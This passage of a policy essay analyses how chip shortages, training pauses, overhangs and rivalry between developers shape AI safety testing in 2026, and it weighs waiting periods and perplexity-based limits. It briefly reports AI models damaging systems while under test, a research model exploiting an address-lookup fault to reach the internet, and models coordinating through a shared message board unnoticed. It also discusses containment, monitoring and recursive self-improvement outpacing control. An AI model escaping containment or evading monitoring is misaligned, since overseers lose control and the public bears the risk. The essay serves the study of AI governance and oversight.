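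At the end of that month OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause severe harm, and divided the team's work among other teams. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports this, citing the Financial Times. Specialists kept doing the work, so the change did not necessarily reduce testing, but no single team was responsible for that work anymore.

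These reports attribute shortened tests to competition and deadlines rather than missing chips. They still support the hurried case, because a shortage that delayed only one developer would add to the same pressure.

A longer testing window can also increase risk. In the July attack, the models did the damage while OpenAI was testing them. With poor containment, extra weeks of testing would have given a model more time to escape.

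### The delays developers chose in 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had slowed down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

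A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, a research model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

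Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

The table groups these delays by how they affect the time available for testing. The last row covers a limited release, which gave a few chosen customers access to a model before most others.

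| Delay | What the developer held up | Length | Effect on the testing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | Up to 2 weeks longer for existing checkpoints |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its best models | 11 days | Little or no gain, since evaluation stopped too |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | No end date by 18 November | Longer |
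| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Unchanged |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos | General release | About 4 months | Longer before general release |

Only the last kind of delay, a hold on a finished model, clearly gives testers more time with it. The other kinds can still make models safer, depending on how the developer uses the time.

### What the time was used for

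OpenAI lists three kinds of work for August: securing the systems in which it trains and tests models, extending its monitoring of their chains of thought, and alignment research, which tries to make models do what people intend. After the attack it rebuilt its research systems with several layers of isolation, and by November it could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. These improvements address the weakness that the attack exposed. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

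Anthropic intended to use the extra weeks to better protect its model weights and improve its models' alignment. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to judge how much those fixes improved safety without knowing how serious the issues were.

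An unplanned shortage would make it much harder to lend pretraining and inference engineers to a safety team, because the developer would need them to adapt its software to unfamiliar chips, recover interrupted runs or serve more customers from fewer racks. When Anthropic postponed pretraining, by contrast, it kept both the engineers and the chips it would have used.

At the normal rate of progress, a six-week delay amounts to a little under two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Amodei called the postponement substantial because the leading American companies are often a few months apart. OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it couldn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

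### What outsiders can verify

Most of what the public knows about these delays comes from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of AI companies, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is good enough to continue.

Anthropic's prospectus gives some support. In October, a month before Amodei's announcement, the company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the model's weights against theft. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. But the prospectus can't show that the company would have been ready to start in November. A developer could describe a delay caused by late chips or a data problem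 as a safety measure, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

OpenAI's August slowdown is no easier to check. The company would not say when the slowdown began or when it expected to return to its normal pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which cites the Guardian.

Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could change this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes giving them employee-like access so that they can check whether a developer is keeping its safety commitments and examine how it trains its models. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published its findings in November, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Pretraining was originally due to start in November, after METR's visit had ended, so METR could not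 have seen during the visit whether Anthropic waited.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators. To confirm the postponement, the evaluators would need access to the training schedule and records of what the chips were doing, as well as permission to publish their findings.

Evaluators could also check whether testing had enough time and compute. A fixed number of weeks means little if testers spend most of them waiting for access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a different standard, under which developers would have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would become a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. If a developer did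 wait for such a document, a shortage couldn't shorten the tests, because the release would be delayed until they were finished. However, the same executives who want an on-time release would decide whether to make an exception.

### Limited releases

A developer can also offer a model to a few customers first. This gives testers more time before the general release, and the developer learns how people use the model while there is still time to fix problems. But any early customer might misuse the model or give others access to it, so a limited release gives less protection than keeping the model in the laboratory.

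Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example from 2026. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous for the public in April, and that an unauthorised group gained access the day of the announcement. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In both accounts, Anthropic's stated reason for holding it back was safety.

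Capacity may also have played a part. Anthropic released Mythos more widely in June, a month after it rented the SpaceX data centres. A general release in April would have added users when Anthropic was already rationing usage. The timing is consistent with both a shortage and a safety decision, so it can't show which mattered more. Some later evidence favours the safety explanation. In late November, when capacity seemed less strained, Anthropic was still holding back some newer models from general release until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect and block misuse.

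A developer may limit a model to a few customers because it is short of chips or because a safeguard is not ready, and the two cases look much the same from the outside. When new chips arrive, a developer that was only short of chips can open the model to everyone, even if testers have not finished, while one that was waiting for a safeguard still has to wait.

### Does any delay help?

Amodei argues that extra time is much more valuable now than in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious extent, so he thinks studying them would have taught researchers little about the risks. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it for alignment.

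On this view, even a shortage that leaves every testing window unchanged could help, because researchers would have longer to study existing models before more dangerous ones appear. They would also have less compute, but the second model of a compute cut suggests that they might still get more safety research done in that time. Unlike capability progress, safety research depends mainly on experiments and staff, so a cut should slow it less. The table uses the survey-based elasticity of 0.4 for safety research and assumes that it loses the same share of compute as everything else.

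| Research compute left | Capability progress slows by | Safety research slows by | Safety research done before the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times as much |
| A quarter | 2.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times as much |
| A tenth | 6 times | 2.5 times | 2.4 times as much |

Nobody has measured how safety research responds to compute, so these numbers are only illustrative. They also assume that the developer spreads the loss equally across its teams. If the developer lost half its research compute but cut the safety team's share by about three-quarters, the benefit would disappear. Superalignment's experience makes an unequal cut quite plausible.

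The opposing view is that developers spend an unplanned delay trying to catch up. Managers look for chips, engineers rewrite software, and everyone has a reason to hurry once supply returns. More time also does little good if nobody is looking for the problem. thezvi notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. A few more months of the same supervision might have made no difference.

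A shortage can delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities and still leave testers with less time for the next model. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many developers the shortage hits. If all of them lose chips together, none has to fear that a rival will pull far ahead, so a cautious company loses little by keeping its testing schedule. If only one company loses chips, its rivals' models keep improving while it waits, and it loses more customers for each week it spends testing than it did before the shortage.

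## When no steady pace is available

A cautious developer can keep to its testing schedule through a shortage only if it trusts its rivals not to exploit the delay. The pace of AI development as a whole also depends on how rivals respond to one another. A pace is steady if developers would return to it after a disturbance, such as a lost shipment of chips or a sudden advance by a rival. If each response provokes a larger one, no steady pace is available.

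A smooth growth curve doesn't show that a pace is steady, because a steady pace is one that developers would return to after a disturbance. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen smoothly since 2024, but no disturbance in that time was large enough to test whether developers would return to that rate.

### One side loses chips and the other presses its lead

Suppose a shortage hits only the developer or country that is behind. The leader could use its larger lead to slow down and test more. If it doesn't slow down, the follower expects to fall further behind, so it looks for chips elsewhere, copies what it can and tests less. Once the follower finds new supplies, the leader fears that the follower will catch up, and speeds up too.

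Amodei defends a version of pressing the lead. In his November essay, he argues that the United States should seek cooperation with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he has also argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US. He wants the US to use its lead to allow for caution, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

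A follower may see this differently. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's first essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. If Chinese leaders believe that, they will see an American offer to slow down together as a request to stay behind.

### Everyone knows the shortage will end

Suppose instead that every developer loses half its chip deliveries and expects them back in a year. Each can spend the year designing its next training run, collecting data and signing contracts for the first new chips. Each expects its rivals to do the same and expects to lose ground if it resumes at its old pace, so they all speed up when supply returns.

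Anthropic may have behaved this way during the crunch of early 2026, when it sharply increased its commitments to buy compute. But its revenue was also soaring, so it might have bought as much without the crunch.

A sprint would be much easier to prepare during a legal pause with a published end date than during the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Nobody knew when the strait would reopen, and keeping engineers and contracts ready for an unknown date is expensive.

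### Held-back progress arrives at once

Even without a race, progress can also build up during a shortage. Suppose a developer's compute falls tenfold for a year while its researchers double software efficiency.

| Time | Training compute a month | Software efficiency | Effective training compute a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Start of the shortage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
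| End of the shortage | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After compute returns | 10 | 2 | 20 |

When compute returns, the developer gains effective compute twice as fast as before the shortage, ten times as fast as the day before compute returned, and twenty times as fast as at the start of the shortage. These figures assume that software efficiency doubles during the shortage, which is reasonable because the equations of the second model of a compute cut give gains of about 1.5-fold to 2.3-fold over such a year.

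New training adds to a large amount of past training, so capability doesn't jump twentyfold. If effective compute was growing 3.5-fold a year when the shortage began, it grows by only 18% during the shortage year, then at about eightfold a year when the chips return. On a logarithmic scale, progress is then about 1.7 times as fast as before the shortage. If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in proportion, it might gain about two points a month instead of a little over one.

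The developer is still behind one that had the same algorithms and kept its ten units of compute throughout, by about ten months when its chips return and a little over four months a year later. The danger is that testers and regulators, after a year of very slow progress, would have to deal with progress ten times as fast almost overnight, possibly at several companies at once.

The jump is larger if chips pile up unused. If a lack of electricity kept new chips in warehouses while the stock grew 3.4-fold, the developer would have 34 units of training compute a month when the shortage ended, instead of 10. Its effective compute would then grow 68 times as fast as at the start of the shortage.

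### The overhang argument against pauses

A common objection to pausing AI is that it creates an overhang, which is progress that developers could have made but held back. During a pause in training, researchers keep finding better algorithms and companies keep buying chips. When the pause ends, developers make one large jump instead of several small steps. Testers then have no intermediate models to learn from and may face a more dangerous model with less preparation.

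annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, uses this argument to choose between two safety rules. One would stop a developer from training its next model while it tests the current one. The other would stop it only from using the current one internally. She prefers the second, partly because delaying training creates an algorithmic overhang.

One estimate suggests that an overhang can cancel nearly all the effect of a short pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a six-week delay to pretraining, like Anthropic's, while research continued. The delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

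Supporters of a longer pause reply that catching up takes time, so the pause still delays dangerous capabilities. In the example above, the developer was still four months late a year after its chips came back. Those months are useful if researchers spend them on safety.

The size of the overhang also depends on what the pause covers. Lifland favours caps on the compute that companies use for AI research, which would slow both training and the discovery of new algorithms. A government could also lift a limit in stages, so developers couldn't use all their accumulated chips and algorithms in one training run.

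Another reply is that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them. They would during a pause of many years, but probably not during a short one, because companies such as Anthropic are already committed to paying for the capacity under long contracts.

The overhang argument is therefore strong against a short pause in training alone and much weaker against a long pause that also restricts research. It also applies less to a physical shortage, such as the loss of Taiwan's fabs. Algorithms would still improve during that shortage, but the missing chips would never have been made, so they couldn't all come into use when it ended.

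### AI research speeds up faster than limits can follow

The pace of AI development can also become unsteady without a shortage. If AI systems do some of the research, a small improvement speeds up the next one. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for people to understand and control the systems.

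Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has a similar worry. He thinks AI-driven research could bring many rapid advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up with those advances.

Agreeing on limits takes time, and that time doesn't shrink as research speeds up. Suppose new models arrive every six months and a legislature needs 21 months to pass a law. Three models arrive before the law passes. If each model instead takes three-quarters as long as the one before, seven arrive, and a limit that legislators designed around the first is badly out of date.

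The intervals couldn't keep shrinking forever, because every model needs chips and time to train. A compute shortage would slow the cycle further, since AI researchers also run on chips. But when the shortage ended, the developer would regain its training compute and its AI researchers at the same time.

### The argument that fast progress restrains itself

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, an essay written after the forecast AI 2027, Leicht argues that a runaway pace is unlikely because AI meets more friction the faster it advances. If he is right, progress does have a steady pace, because this friction would slow a developer that moved too fast.

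Leicht expects friction from strained organisations, competition for compute and public backlash. A company whose product suddenly becomes popular has to hire people for reliability, marketing and legal work, and then managers for them. Its leaders pay less attention to research, and its culture may become less inventive. He considers this organisational strain the weakest of the three effects. He also doubts that a small, research-focused rival would take over, since the leading companies have contracts for most of the scarce chips.

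The trade-off over compute, between serving customers and doing research, is simpler. The number of chips a developer has in a given year depends mostly on decisions it made years earlier. If AI becomes much more useful after those decisions, customers want more of the chips and less remains for research. Cheaper models don't fully solve this. If an agent can work for twice as long and people use it twice as often, it needs four times the compute, while in Leicht's example prices fall only threefold in a year.

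He also expects a backlash against very fast change. Workers and institutions had time to adapt to the slow automation of farming, but the sudden automation of weaving led to violent uprisings. If AI took over jobs as quickly as machines took over weaving, politicians could win support by restricting it.

Leicht concedes that progress could overcome these limits. AI might speed up AI research, or help people build chip factories faster. Developers might also stop selling their best models and use the chips for research, but he thinks investors would want to see the technology working in the real economy before they paid for the next step. He thinks AI is unlikely to accelerate research, partly because many groups of good software engineers have failed to reach the frontier. He admits that his argument may not persuade people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly without more chips.

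### What happened in 2026

The capacity crunch of early 2026 is evidence against Leicht's argument about compute. Demand outgrew supply, as he would have predicted, but Anthropic seems to have rationed its customers' access and protected its research. Its higher revenue then paid for more chips. A longer shortage might have forced a different choice.

His argument about organisations proved more accurate, though not for the reason he gave. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their training because their safeguards hadn't kept up with their models. There is little sign that bureaucracy had made their researchers less inventive. The known pauses in training lasted weeks.

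The public backlash mostly hit planned data centres, in Texas and elsewhere, so it will reduce compute only later. National leaders were less willing to slow AI. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

Some evidence also suggests that AI progress is accelerating. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). OpenAI says its pretraining improved much faster in 2026, but attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no comparable speed-up through September, so AI's help with research had not yet clearly sped up publicly measured progress.

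The events of 2026 therefore support a weak version of Leicht's view. Frictions can interrupt progress for some weeks, but nothing that year shows they would stop a developer whose research had started to accelerate.

### Leader, follower and government

A leader that slows down gives up sales and part of its lead in return for safer models. A follower has more to gain by continuing, since it can catch up while the leader tests. Its weaker models are also less dangerous, so slowing down would improve safety less.

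A small example shows why two developers might race even though both would prefer a slower pace. Suppose the market is worth 10 points, and the leader gets 6 and the follower 4 if they move at the same speed. If only one races, it takes 2 points from the other. Each developer that races also lowers both developers' scores by 1 point through accidents and rushed releases. Each cell gives the leader's points first.

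| | Follower slows | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader slows | 6, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Leader races | 7, 1 | 4, 2 |

Each developer gets 1 point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. The leader ends up with 4 points and the follower with 2, although they would have had 6 and 4 if both had slowed down. If each developer's racing took away more than 2 points from both of them, both would slow down without any agreement.

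If a shortage leaves the follower unable to race, the leader no longer risks falling to 3 points. But it still gets 7 by racing and only 6 by slowing down, so removing that risk isn't enough to make it slow down.

A government can make slowing down the better choice for both developers by fining them more than 1 point for racing. It also has a reason to act that the developers lack, because it can count harm to the public that the table leaves out. Mathur reports that Amodei wants binding rules partly because one company that ignores a voluntary standard could endanger everyone. But governments also compete with each other, and no higher authority can fine them.

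Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

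The example treats the choice as a single decision, but real developers choose again every month. They can agree to slow down and punish a rival that cheats, if they detect the cheating quickly. The need for quick detection is a good argument for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, a commitment that OpenAI has matched.

Slowing down may also hurt developers less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced its delay, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Some funds had to buy the shares because an index was adding the company that day, so the rise can't show what investors thought of the delay, except that they didn't panic.

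### Waiting before a new model helps build its successor

Amodei's November essay proposes a "waiting period" to slow recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days at first, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

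Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. Once it has cleared a model for internal use, its staff can use the model during the wait for security, alignment and safety work. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, which the company could end.

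Lifland estimated how much such rules would delay later milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026) did the same in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
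| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The delays add up because the wait applies to one model after another. They are still modest, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

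A developer could weaken the rule by releasing many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" better than the last. annawang's version prevents this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. Developers would also file a fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor, who could check when the wait began. Anthropic's rule has no such public check, and Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research.

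During a general shortage, developers would find the 14-day wait fairly easy to keep. It takes up about 8% of a six-month development cycle, but only 4% if scarce chips stretch the cycle to a year. The temptation to skip the wait is greater if only one developer is short of chips or data, because that developer has the most to gain from a new model that can do the same research with fewer chips or write training text to replace lost data. It might not keep to a voluntary rule, whereas a legal one would bind its rivals too.

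The wait would do less at the end of a shortage. It delays only the research help that a new model provides, so it wouldn't stop a developer from putting all the chips it regained into a larger training run. In the tenfold-cut example, effective training compute would still jump to twenty times its level at the start of the shortage. The rule could slow later progress by making the developer wait before using the resulting model to design another.

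### Shared limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would limit the capability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to share their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss that developers track in pretraining. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a value of 0.7 means the model is on average about as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

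Free Press Journal lists the values at which OpenAI noticed new abilities:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | More new abilities, though OpenAI doesn't know which |

Pachocki, quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". One such milestone could be a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits, each with its own milestone, would follow. Amodei also wants thresholds that developers couldn't cross without better safety and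 security. He would have a qualified agency set them, but his essay gives no values for them.

Perplexity misses a lot of progress. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which perplexity doesn't capture. Developers also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their models' scores are hard to compare. thezvi still thinks the measure is useful. He quotes a METR employee who considers it a better basis for pacing than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

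A chip shortage would make these limits easier to stay within, since developers would approach them more slowly. A text shortage would weaken the limits, because developers would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.

When supply returns, limits on capability should work better than a waiting period. They apply to the finished model, so it doesn't matter whether its abilities come from new chips or from algorithmic improvements that built up during the shortage. Successive limits would also divide an overhang into smaller steps, because a developer would have to stop at each limit until monitoring had improved.

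Several developers might then reach the same limit within weeks of each other, each suspecting that another would cross it first. In the two-developer example, an agreement without a penalty fails at this point. A limit would be more likely to hold if outside evaluators could see the score during training and a regulator could stop the run. Governments would have to give them those powers before chips became available again.
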